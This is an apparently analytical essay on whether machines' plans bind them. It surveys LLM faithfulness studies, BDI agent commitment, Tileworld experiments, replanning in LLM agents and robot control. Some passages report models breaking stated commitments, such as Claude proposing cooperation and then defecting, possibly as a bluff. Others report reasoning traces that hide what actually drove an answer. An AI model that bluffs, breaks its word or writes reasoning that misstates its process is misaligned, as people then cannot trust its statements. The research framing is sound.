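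In Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), models played poker and had to write their decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted that line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a program to search the models' prose for phrases such as "should raise", the measured rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. Most of that was measurement error, because a player's reasoning mentions several moves before settling on one.

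In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the chance it needed to justify a call at 16.7%. It wrote down a rule to raise if the difference exceeded 5 percentage points, but then decided to call because it judged the hand marginal. About a third of the errors that Wang could interpret were misapplied rules like this one, and 99.5% of those were too cautious. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Haiku may have intended to follow the rule and then abandoned it out of caution, or it may have stated the rule without ever adopting it. Either way, the failure came before the decision to call, and that decision did control what Haiku did.

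Poker is a fairly weak test of this, though, because the model writes its decision immediately before it acts. Wang's low rates concern intentions in action, and a plan for twenty moves later could fail much more often.

A model can fail to act on what it knows without ever having decided to act. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often models correctly judge that they need a tool with how often they call one. When every task required an external tool, the first rate exceeded the second by 42.58 percentage points for one large Qwen3 model, and by 1.96 for the version that reasons before answering. Judging that a tool is necessary is not yet intending to use it, just as someone can believe that only a dentist can help without intending to see one. Reasoning first may lead the model to form that intention.

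A model can also act on its intention and still fail. In a set of biochemical search problems, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces and reliably acted on that intention. But the strength of the stated intention did not correlate with how rare or novel their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. The paper calls this "an intention-ability gap, not an intention-action gap". The models' intentions constrained what they did, but the models were bad at exploring.

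### Cutting and altering written reasoning

If a model's written reasoning works as a plan, changing it should change what the model does next. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests of this on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting a model's reasoning short tests whether the model needs it, while inserting an error tests whether the reasoning constrains what follows. If a model can multiply 17 by 6 without notes, removing its notes would make no difference, but if someone changed them to say that the product is 112, the model might copy the mistake. In that case, the notes would constrain the model even though it didn't need them.

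Sometimes a model's answer changes while its written reasoning stays nearly the same. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the example of a misleading hint that changes the answer but is never mentioned in the reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question on different occasions, its step-by-step reasoning was usually very similar, though GPT-4o was an exception.

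When editing a model's written reasoning doesn't change its answer, the model may still have a plan that constrains what it does. It may have settled on the answer internally and then written reasoning to go with it, in which case the edit shows only that the text was not the plan. Similarly, if someone tore the Sunday page out of the traveller's diary, she would still fly home, because the page only recorded her intention.

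A model whose answer changes when its written reasoning is altered isn't necessarily constrained by an intention, since it may only be copying the last number it sees. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to altered reasoning depends on where the answer appears in that reasoning, and that models follow an explicitly written answer even when their own correct computation gives a different one.

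*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closer to testing a decision. Models moved around a simple grid, and the researchers transplanted the opening of the reasoning from one decision into another. When the model had to act immediately afterward, its action followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing the model's internal activity during the reasoning gave only limited control. At least in this setting, the written reasoning seems to contain much of the decision and to govern the move.

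### Promises

Models also make promises to people and to each other. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), models stated how committed they were to following their instructions, and a judge scored each statement from 1 to 5. Every run scored at least 4. After a scenario that put them under pressure, Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%.

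The few failures look most like cases where pressure overrode the model's intention or led the model to revise it. But the successes do not show that the promises had any effect. Every model promised, so there are no runs without a promise for comparison, and the models might have complied just as often without promising. To find out, one would have to run the same scenario with the promise deleted, and again with a lukewarm promise in its place.

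*From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from a game in which two models exchange messages and then each choose to cooperate or defect. In one trial, Claude proposed that both cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. Its proposal may have been a bluff or a sincere plan that it dropped. In another trial, Claude described the option of defecting as cooperation. A model that confuses the options might carry out its intention and still appear to break its word. The exchanges were selected, so we cannot infer from them how common each kind of case is.

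*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things their set-up makes impossible. For example, a chatbot with no memory between conversations and no way to start one might say that it will check on you tomorrow. If it wrongly assumes that it can, it may intend to do so until the conversation ends. The traveller in the jammed lift still had her intention but couldn't act on it, whereas the chatbot will no longer have its intention by tomorrow.

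### Think of a number

A model can also claim to have settled something when it may not have. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. Each conversation contains a reply saying that the model has thought of a number, followed by a single question, such as "Is it 4?" Huang and colleagues asked each of the ten possible questions 200 times.

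If a model really picks a number, sticks to it and answers honestly, its chances of saying yes to the ten questions must add up to 1. Suppose it picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40%. It will then say yes to "Is it 7?" 60% of the time and to "Is it 3?" 40% of the time, and it will never say yes to the others. Any other mixture gives the same total, because for each number it might have picked, exactly one of the ten questions deserves a yes. If p(i) is the chance that it picks i,

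P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = p(1) + … + p(10) = 1

This assumes that the model picks its number before seeing the question.

The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models. These models answered no to almost every number, so they would have answered no even to the one they had supposedly chosen. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a one-in-ten guess was to be right. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, and three models came near 1, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085.

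A total near 1 is not enough, since a model that said yes at random to a tenth of all questions would get it too. GPT-4o's good score with ten numbers looks like luck, because when Huang and colleagues varied the range, the same model scored 2.18 with three numbers to choose from, 1.6 with five and 0.08 with twenty.

There is another reason to doubt that GPT-4o had chosen a number. Its reply claiming to have thought of one appears to be the same scripted sentence every time. Apart from small rounding differences, a model's internal activity depends on the text it has processed, and chance normally enters only when the program picks the next token. So GPT-4o should have been in virtually the same state just before the question in all 2,000 conversations. If that state had included a chosen number, it would have been the same number each time, and the model should nearly always have said yes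 to it. Instead, it said yes to 7 in 60.5% of cases, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, so it favored some numbers but apparently had not chosen one.

A second test is less persuasive. In each game, the model is asked to think of an object and then answer up to 250 questions about whether the object is heavier, longer or harder than other things. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that it had no particular object in mind. But it still contradicted itself in 158 games when they told it at every step which object it was supposed to have chosen, so most of the contradictions must have some other cause.

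Models do much better when they can write things down. In a third test, which involves rearranging a hidden list of numbers over several steps, DeepSeek-R1 was right in all 150 trials because it worked through the list in its reasoning. Huang and colleagues call this a bypass. It may be one if the question is whether a model can remember something without writing it down, but a person who writes a number on a slip of paper and answers from it has still chosen a number.

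In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), a newer model, GPT-5.1, hosts the game and says it is thinking of a secret five-letter word. When the player asks it to be honest, it answers that it has no stored word and was only role-playing. This answer fits the other evidence but is weak evidence itself, because models often describe their own workings wrongly. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku told Lindsey and colleagues that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but they found from its features that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

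"I've thought of a number" is therefore best described as a sentence the model produced without having chosen a number. The answers alone cannot rule out that the model had represented a 7 somewhere and never used it. To check, researchers would have to find such a representation before asking the question, change it to a 3 and see whether any answer changes.

### Telling the cases apart

Researchers can test a model's plan much as the engineer tested the cleaning robot's, by saving the conversation just after the plan forms and rerunning it with one change. They might remove whatever competes with the plan, or put a different plan in its place. If the model did not follow its original plan, we would expect these results:

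| What lay behind the plan | Remove the competing influence | Replace the plan |
|---|---|---|
| An intention that something defeated | The model carries out the plan | The model carries out the new plan if nothing competes with it |
| An intention that the model revised | The model keeps the plan if the competing influence caused the revision | Its behaviour changes, at least until it revises the new plan |
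| An idle intention | No change | No change |
| No intention | No change | No change |

If researchers replace the plan only in the text, the result could mislead them, because the model may treat the new sentence as an instruction. They would also need to change the internal state behind the sentence, if they can find one.

The last two rows are identical, which is the difficulty that the cleaning robot's unused entry raised. Researchers can make progress on it with language models, because they can compare an internal state with others of its kind that do affect what the model writes. They could search for a poem in which a word's features are as active at the line break as they are in poems where the line ends with that word, even though this line ends with a different one. Then they could suppress every rival word. If the word still had no effect on the line, and removing its features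 changed nothing the model wrote, they would have found a state of a kind that normally governs the output but in this case does not. "Habit" would not qualify, because it began to shape the line once "rabbit" was suppressed.

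## How tightly should a machine's intentions bind it?

Researchers have to search a language model's internal activity to find its plan for a rhyme, because nobody designed it to plan rhymes. In an older type of program, the designer writes a store of intentions into the code and has to decide how much influence they have. BDI agents are programs of this type, modelled on the planning theory, with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. According to *Planning Agents*, the first one implemented was PRS, in 1987. A year later, Bratman and colleagues published the design in which plans limit how much further reasoning a program has to do.

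### One turn of the cycle

A BDI agent repeatedly runs the same loop. Suppose the household robot is washing the windows on Sunday morning and intends to continue until noon.

It first updates its beliefs from its sensors, which detect crumbs in the hall, a nearly empty bottle of detergent, and water spreading from under the washing machine. It then generates three options from these beliefs: vacuum the hall, order detergent, and mop up the water.

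Next the robot filters the options against its current intentions. It can order detergent without stopping work, so that option passes. Vacuuming and mopping would both mean leaving the windows, so the robot rejects them. This saves time because the robot never works out how much a clean hall would be worth.

A second test, the override, readmits options that conflict with the plan but are important enough to consider anyway. If the designer has written a rule that water on the floor always counts as important, the override readmits mopping but not vacuuming. The robot then compares mopping with continuing to wash the windows, and it may keep washing if the water turns out to be a small splash.

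The robot then adopts the winning option, takes one step towards it, and removes any intention it has completed or can no longer carry out. Finally, it decides whether to reconsider its remaining intentions or go straight back to the start of the loop.

Each kind of constraint is handled by a separate part of this program, so a designer could remove one and leave the others running. The robot's intentions control its conduct because it takes its next step from the stored intentions. They constrain its deliberation through the filter, and by giving it the problem of finding means. The rational requirement works differently than it does in people. The traveller can accept a dinner that clashes with her flight and be open to criticism for it, but a designer can give the robot a consistency check that it can't skip.

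Most of the difficulty is in setting the override. If it is too sensitive, the robot wastes time stopping to think about every splash before going back to the windows. If it isn't sensitive enough, the robot keeps working on the windows while the kitchen floods. The test also has to be crude because, as with people deciding whether to reconsider, a careful one would use up the time it was meant to save.

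### When an agent may drop an intention

The best-known formal definition from this tradition is by Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*. The "choice" in the title is the agent's selection, from everything it might want, of outcomes that can all come about together. The "commitment" is that it keeps a chosen goal until certain conditions are met. In outline, an agent has a persistent goal that p be true if

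GOAL(p later) ∧ BEL(not p) ∧ [GOAL(p later) lasts until BEL(p) or BEL(never p)]

An agent has a persistent goal that p if it has chosen that p will be true, believes that p is not true yet, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. A looser version also lets the agent give up the goal if it stops believing some further condition q. For example, a robot might have the goal of clean windows only on condition that its owner wants them clean. An intention to do something is a persistent goal of having done it while believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes doing it by accident.

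Cohen and Levesque define an agent's commitment by when it can drop its goals. If a robot drops a goal on a whim, it never had an intention in their sense. This rules out one kind of intention that doesn't constrain the agent, but only by definition. The definition also deals more with keeping a goal than with acting on it. A robot could keep the goal of clean windows for years and keep putting off the cleaning. Cohen and Levesque exclude this with a separate assumption that agents do not put off their goals forever.

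Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, credit Rao and Georgeff with three commitment strategies, called blind, single-minded and open-minded. Applied to the windows, they differ as follows:

| Strategy | The robot keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes the windows are clean |
| Single-minded | it believes the windows are clean, or that it cannot clean them |
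| Open-minded | it believes the windows are clean, or clean windows are no longer one of its goals |

If its ladder breaks and it cannot get another, the blindly committed robot keeps trying to reach the upstairs windows, while the single-minded one stops. If the owner decides to demolish the house, the single-minded robot keeps washing the windows, because it still can. The open-minded robot stops if its goals depend on what the owner wants.

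The open-minded robot's rule doesn't mention impossibility, so whether the robot ignores the broken ladder depends on how its goals are related to its beliefs. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff represent an agent's beliefs as trees of possible futures. They describe a politician called Phil who can stand again for the House of Representatives, run for the Senate, or retire. He doesn't seriously consider retiring, so his goal tree is his belief tree without the retirement branch. Cutting the goal tree further gives his intentions.

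Phil values keeping his House seat at 200, winning a Senate seat at 300 and losing the Senate race at 100, so running for the Senate is better only if his chance of winning is above 50%. If an opinion poll puts that chance at 60%, running is worth 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100, or 220, so he can cut the House branch too.

In this logic, an agent can have a goal only if it believes some possible future achieves it. Once the open-minded robot believes that no possible future contains clean windows, it can no longer have them as a goal, so it gives up as well. But an open-minded agent's intentions can change whenever its goals do, even if that is every hour.

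None of the three strategies includes a test for whether an achievable goal is still worth pursuing. In *Intentions*, Singh doubts that any purely qualitative rule can determine how long an agent should persist, because the answer depends on the benefits and drawbacks of its actions and on how much computation it takes to work them out.

### Bobby and the groceries

A rule for dropping intentions also does not settle when the agent should act on them. Van Zee and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot called Bobby. The first version sets out to buy beer, is told to clean the house, then to clear snow off a car, and finishes none of these jobs. Its manufacturer makes it more persistent. The new Bobby is asked to cook dinner for seven o'clock. It waits until just before the shop closes to buy the food, but an open bridge delays it and it comes home with nothing. A third version agrees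 to shop at two, but at noon accepts a three-hour cleaning job and misses the shopping.

The second Bobby never abandoned its intention, and it would satisfy Cohen and Levesque's definition until the shop closed. Van Zee and colleagues therefore write every intention as a pair (a, t), meaning action a at time t. For coherence, they require the agent to believe it possible to carry out all its intentions together.

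For example, Bobby has enough money to buy food or cleaning equipment but not both. It believes that it can buy food at time 0, and that it can buy equipment at time 1. But if ◇₀ means "it is possible at time 0 that", the combined statement

◇₀(do(food)₀ ∧ do(equip)₁)

is false. Bobby cannot have both intentions, even though each would be fine without the other.

Once Bobby intends to buy food, it can believe that it will have some, and so can intend to cook. Van Zee and colleagues call a belief that depends on an intention in this way a weak belief. If Bobby discovers that it has no money, it has to give up the intention to buy food, then the belief that it will have food, and then the intention to cook.

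Bobby can adopt a plan as long as it doesn't believe that the plan's conditions will fail. This lets it plan dinner before it knows whether the guests are coming, but the requirement is weaker than Bratman's demand for means and can have strange results. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, and could pay for both only by robbing a bank at time 1. The two intentions are coherent, and the database may imply that Bobby will rob the bank. Van Zee and colleagues acknowledge this complication. A designer who wants intentions to bind a machine tightly also has to control which means the machine may use to carry out those intentions.

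### Turning back and forth

We can place machines on a scale by how tightly their intentions bind them. The blind robot is at the upper end because it never reopens a question until it believes it has succeeded. A robot at the lower end always has a plan but reopens every question at every step, so each plan lasts only one step.

Such a robot can do badly even if it always chooses what looks best. Suppose it is in the middle of a corridor, five metres from the windows at one end and five metres from the way to the gutters at the other. Clean windows are worth 51 points and clear gutters 50. The robot loses one point for each metre it travels and one each time it compares the two jobs. Its error in comparing them is typically about 10 points, so the windows come out ahead in only about 54% of comparisons.

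A robot that compares the jobs once and sticks to the result pays one point for thinking and five for walking. Since it chooses either job about half the time, it ends up with about 50.5 − 6, or 44.5 points. A robot that compares them again before every metre might begin like this:

| Comparison | Estimate for windows | Estimate for gutters | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 47 | 1 m towards the windows |
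| 2 | 44 | 55 | Back in the middle |
| 3 | 49 | 53 | 1 m towards the gutters |
| 4 | 60 | 48 | Back in the middle |

The robot has spent eight points and is back where it started. If we treat each comparison as a coin toss, we can work out how long this will last on average. When the robot is x metres from the middle, its next step takes it to x + 1 or x − 1. The average of (x + 1)² and (x − 1)² is x² + 1, so the square of its distance from the middle grows by one per step on average. It stops 5 metres from the middle, when that square reaches 25, so it takes 25 steps on average. It also makes 25 comparisons on average, so it spends 50 points to earn about 50.5.

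This exaggerates the problem, because a sensible robot would notice that the job it is walking towards is getting closer. Each metre towards the windows improves their score relative to the alternative by two points. With the same errors, the average walk is then between 10 and 11 metres, which leaves the robot with about 30 points, still much worse than the robot that decided once.

The designer could instead let the robot compare the jobs without limit but switch only if the other job is ahead by 20 points. It would then walk straight to its first choice about nine times in ten, though it would still spend resources on every comparison. The designer therefore has to choose both how often the robot reconsiders and how large a lead makes it switch.

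Reconsidering had little value here because the jobs were almost equally good and the robot learned nothing on the way. Suppose instead that the owner might already have washed the windows, and that finding this out early would save the robot 20 points. If checking loses the robot one point, it is worthwhile when there is more than a 5% chance that he has washed them.

### Bold and cautious agents

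Researchers began testing this trade-off experimentally around 1990. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a simulated world with a single robot, which moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and fills holes with tiles. They could adjust how the robot reasoned and how quickly and unpredictably the world changed. Holes and tiles appear and disappear as the robot works, so a plan can become pointless before the robot completes it, and the world keeps changing while the robot thinks.

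In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation in which agents score points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which reconsider only after completing a plan, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity, and varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because their plans usually remained good and they spent no time checking them. When it changed quickly, cautious agents could do better because they noticed when a hole disappeared or a better one appeared. Slower planning reduced the advantage of caution, since cautious agents plan most often.

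In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer Tileworld. The robot now had to refuel, could build stockpiles of tiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, so it had more to think about. Pollack tested 14 strengths of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks of the simulated clock.

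The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate of change, and its advantage was greatest in the middle of the range. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest rate, because scores varied widely, or at the fastest, because both agents failed at nearly everything.

Pollack attributes the peak to two effects. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so filtering saves more. But it can also complete fewer of the available tasks, so each opportunity it misses matters more. In slow worlds, filtering saves little because the agent has plenty of time to think.

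Pollack presents this as a replication, but the results do not completely match Kinny and Georgeff's. Commitment never became a disadvantage in her fast worlds, whereas their cautious agents could overtake the bold ones. It is hard to say why, because the two testbeds differed in several ways. She also found that raising or lowering commitment beyond a certain point made no further difference, so the exact setting seems to matter less near the ends of the scale, at least in the Tileworld.

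### How often a language model should replan

Designers of language-model agents face the same choice. They commonly have the model reason before every action, which puts it near the lower end of the scale because each new plan can replace the last. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning this often is a good idea.

They describe the decision as a comparison of benefit and cost. The benefit of replanning is the expected value of continuing with a new plan minus the expected value of continuing with the old one. The cost has three parts, which are the text the model has to write, the time this takes, and the instability that comes from changing plans. They model the instability as

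k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k sets the scale. With invented values of k = 10 and Q = 0.6, replanning at every step costs 4 points, while replanning every fourth step costs 1. An agent whose plans were all perfect would pay nothing, because it would have no reason to zigzag. Paglieri and colleagues do not calculate this cost in their experiments, but look for its effects on behaviour.

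One of their test environments is Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The open model Llama 3.3 70B played it 100 times at each planning frequency, without any special training:

| How often the model planned | Average score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps worked best. Planning at every step was hardly better than not planning at all, even though the model wrote about 70 times as much.

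The other main environment is a network of connected points in which the agent sees only its surroundings and has to find a target. Paglieri and colleagues measured backtracking directly by counting how often the agent returned to the point where it had been two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most. Agents that never planned also backtracked often, while those that planned at moderate intervals did so less.

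Unlike the Tileworld, these environments wait for the agent to finish thinking, so the harm from frequent replanning did not come from delay. Instability is one likely reason, but Paglieri and colleagues also suggest that longer texts may distract the model from what matters. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its own reasoning, a problem unrelated to how often an agent should replan.

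The best planning frequency also depends on the model and the task. Gemini did best on the network when it planned once or not at all, perhaps because the task was easy for it. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse at Crafter as it planned more. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so planning every four steps is not a rule for current agents. The finding that more planning can make an agent worse, even when it has all the time it needs, is more likely to last.

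When told to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the 8B model, first on 1,024 example games played by the larger model and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for playing well. It learned to choose when to replan, and scored 0.387 while writing only 1,714 tokens per game. A version trained in the same two stages but without plans scored 0.298. Without the example games, the version that could plan scored lower (0.210) than the version that could not (0.274).

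Paglieri and colleagues used another language model to judge how the trained model treated its plans. By its judgments, the trained model completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% before reinforcement learning, and 41% of its new plans were justified, up from 35%. A new plan counted as justified if something unexpected had happened or the old plan was complete, so the two measures may overlap. They suggest some improvement, but the model still often changed plans without good reason.

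These experiments mainly vary how long a plan lasts. While a plan is in force, the model is shown it and told to consult it, but nothing in the program makes the model follow it. In one game, the trained model had a sensible plan to craft an item but did not check whether the furnace it needed was within reach. A BDI agent with a test for preconditions could have caught the mistake. A language model has to learn to make such checks, and no filter prevents it from pursuing an option that conflicts with its plan.

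### A different standard for machines

The experiments test which degree of binding gets the best results. Bratman suggested in 1992 that results may be the right standard for a machine planner but not for a person.

For people, his test of whether a habit of not reconsidering is beneficial in the long run applies only when the person does not stop to deliberate. Suppose the traveller does stop on Saturday and sees that staying until Tuesday would be better, even counting the trouble of changing her plans. The usefulness of her habit is then no reason to fly. If she flew anyway because sticking to plans is generally a good policy, she would be guilty of what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is following a useful rule despite seeing that breaking it would do more good.

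Bratman attributes an unrestricted version of this approach to McClennen. In this version, if a policy of sticking to plans has the best results overall, the agent should follow it even after thinking about the case and finding a better option. Bratman conjectured that it may be suitable for specifying the general design of a machine planner with limited resources.

This makes sense from the designer's point of view. She chooses one program for thousands of Sundays and wants the one that does best on average. If the robot would turn back and forth when allowed to reopen its plans whenever it seems to see something better, she will forbid it to reopen them, even though it will then sometimes pass up a real improvement. Smart's objection does not trouble her, because she is not following the rule herself in a case where she can see that it fails.

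The toxin puzzle shows how tightly a designer might want a machine's intentions to bind it. Suppose the billionaire makes his offer to robots and decides whether to pay by reading their code at midnight. A designer would build a robot that drinks the toxin rather than one that doesn't, because it would end up $990,000 ahead. Her choice would be rational, but it would not follow that drinking in the afternoon is rational for the robot, or for a person in its place.

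A supporter of McClennen could reject the division between people and machines, since resolute choice is meant for people too. The division has also become less clear since 1992. Bratman contrasted people, who reflect on their plans, with a design that somebody else specifies. A language-model agent has a designer, but it can also write out an argument for abandoning its plan halfway through a task. Its designer can still ask which policy works best over many tasks. But if we ask whether the agent has good reason to continue after finding a better option, Smart's objection applies to it as much as to the traveller.

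## What could a machine do with a plan it is free to ignore?

The robot that compared the windows with the gutters before every metre lost most of its reward by turning back. Yet engineers routinely build controllers that replan at every step, and use them to keep walking robots upright and steer small racing cars. The method is called receding-horizon control, or model predictive control. At each step the controller plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first, measures where it has ended up, and plans again from there. Lee (2026) writes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the remaining actions are "not commitments to future actions".

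### Sixteen metres to a bucket

At each step the controller chooses the actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that make this total as small as possible:

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + Φ(x_N)

Here x₀ is the machine's best estimate of its present state, and N is the number of steps it plans ahead. A model f predicts each later state from the one before, so xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ). The function ℓ gives the cost of a single step. The terminal cost Φ depends on the state at the end of the plan and stands in for everything afterwards. The plan must also stay within limits such as the motor's top speed.

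Suppose the cleaning robot has to fetch a bucket 16 metres down a corridor and plans three steps ahead. Moving m metres in one step adds a penalty of m² points, because fast movement drains the battery. Ending the plan r metres from the bucket adds a penalty of r² points. Moving slightly further in any step adds about 2m points per extra metre and removes about 2r, so the total penalty is lowest when each move equals the distance left at the end. The three moves and the remaining distance are then each a quarter of the total, so the robot plans to move 4 metres in each step.

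After the second step, the robot is 9 metres from the bucket. The owner then moves the bucket to a spot 4 metres behind the robot.

| Step | Where the bucket is | Planned moves (metres) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 m ahead | 4, 4, 4 | Moves forward 4 m |
| 2 | 12 m ahead | 3, 3, 3 | Moves forward 3 m |
| 3 | 4 m behind | −1, −1, −1 | Moves back 1 m |

At step 1 the robot planned to move 4 metres at step 2. When step 2 comes it moves only 3, although nothing in the corridor has changed. It now has three steps to approach the bucket, while the old plan had only two left. At step 3 it reverses, although its last plan was to go forward. It needs no override to do this, because the old plan never filtered its options.

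### What the unused moves are for

The robot uses the later moves in its plan to evaluate the first one. Moving 1 metre at step 1 adds a penalty of 1 point, while moving 4 metres adds 16, so the shorter move looks better by itself. But the best continuation adds 75 points after the shorter move and 48 after the longer one, so the longer move has the lower total, 64 points against 76. A controller that counted only the first move's penalty would stay where it was.

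Lee shows how badly that can go with a system whose error grows unless the controller corrects it. Suppose the error doubles at every step. A controller that looks one step ahead and has no terminal cost never makes a correction, because its calculation includes the cost of correcting but not the benefit. However often it replans, the error goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. With a terminal cost weighted three times as heavily as the cost of acting, the error halves at every step.

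So the later moves do constrain the robot's choice of first move, but only within a single calculation. Once it has made that move, it can choose anything at the next step.

The leftover moves also give the next search a starting point, which engineers call a warm start. Many controllers find a plan by improving a guess. At step 2 the robot can take the two moves it has not made, add a move of zero at the end, and start from 4, 4, 0. That plan has a penalty of 48 points, compared with 144 for no movement and 36 for the best plan. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) tested warm starts on a control problem with 440 variables, solved 60 times in a row. The solver typically needed 13 rounds of improvement from scratch and 3 from the previous solution.

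At step 3 the old plan is a poor starting point for the search, because continuing with 3, 3, 0 would take the robot away from the bucket and incur a penalty of 118 points, compared with 16 for standing still. Starting there makes the search take longer but doesn't rule out any plan. The search still arrives at −1, −1, −1, because this problem has only one best plan and no worse ones where the search could get stuck.

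In harder problems, a robot's old plan can limit what it does even though nothing in its program forbids the alternatives. If a table blocks the way, the robot can go round it on the left or the right, but a search that starts from a plan to go left may never reach the plans that go right. *On the Stability of Nonlinear Receding Horizon Control* (2021) therefore models the chosen action as depending on both the state and the warm start, the plan from which the search begins.

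A leftover plan can also give the machine an acceptable option when it finds nothing better. Lee explains that, given an accurate model and suitable terminal conditions, the old plan with one more action added is always acceptable at the next step, so the controller can only improve on it. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this extended plan as its warm start and in its proof that the system remains stable. In *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking* (2021), the program that searches for a better plan can fall back on the old one.

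### Robots that plan in blocks

Many newer robots use a neural network to predict a block of actions, often called a chunk, from camera images. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), the robot carries out the entire block before it looks again. In *Diffusion Policy* (2023), the robot carries out only part of each block before replanning. The reason to stop early is that later actions rely on increasingly old information, as *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) points out.

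Discarding too much of the block can leave a robot stuck, though. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, had a robot arm pick cubes from a conveyor belt. One version of its network predicted blocks that began with almost no movement. When the robot replanned early, it saw nearly the same scene and predicted the same slow start, so it never reached for the cube. Every plan included the reach, but always in the part the robot discarded. This version did best when it carried out 15 of the 20 actions in each block, succeeding in 67% of 45 trials. A version with less training did best with 5 actions, so the best number depends on the network.

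How long a robot should follow a plan before replanning may also vary within a task. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) trains a robot to carry out more of a block of planned actions during stable phases and to replan sooner when it has to react quickly. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) still lists how long to continue before replanning as an open question.

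### Fixed, favoured and free actions

Large networks are slow enough that the world changes while they compute. A robot that waits for each new block of actions moves in fits and starts. If it keeps moving and switches as soon as the new block arrives, the two blocks may not fit together. The old one might take the arm over an obstacle while the new one takes it underneath. Jumping from one to the other jerks the arm, and averaging them can send it towards the obstacle.

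Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced real-time chunking to deal with this. The robot computes the next block of actions while carrying out the current one. It holds fixed the actions it will have performed before the new block is ready. It favours the old block's remaining actions but can change them, and it chooses freely after the old block ends.

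The network makes a block by starting with random numbers and refining them over a few rounds. In each round, real-time chunking adds a correction that pulls the new block towards the old one. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the pull on each action. Suppose a block has 16 actions, computing it takes as long as 4 actions, and the robot starts a new one every 5 actions. The weights are then:

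| Action in the new block | Weight on the old plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | Fixed |
| 5 to 11 | Falls from 0.71 to 0.01 | Favoured |
| 12 to 16 | 0 | Free |

The middle weights are c(eᶜ − 1) ÷ (e − 1), where c falls in equal steps from 7/8 to 1/8. They drop quickly at first, so the old plan matters much less after a few actions.

Black and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. It performed better under delay than the alternatives, and its success rate rose steadily as it replanned more often. Giving some weight to the plan's later actions worked somewhat better than fixing the first few and ignoring the rest, particularly when the delay was short. This is fairly direct evidence that a plan can be useful by influencing later choices without settling them.

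The researchers also ran 480 trials on real two-armed robots, with six tasks that included making a bed and lighting a candle with a match. Adding 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow real-time chunking, whereas robots that paused to compute became steadily slower. Averaging the blocks under added delay made the robots shake so badly that their protective stop triggered. Real-time chunking finished tasks sooner than the pausing method even when the researchers excluded the pauses, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. Its main drawback is that it needs extra computation in every round. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) uses the same method with blocks of 32 actions and starts a new block every 5 actions.

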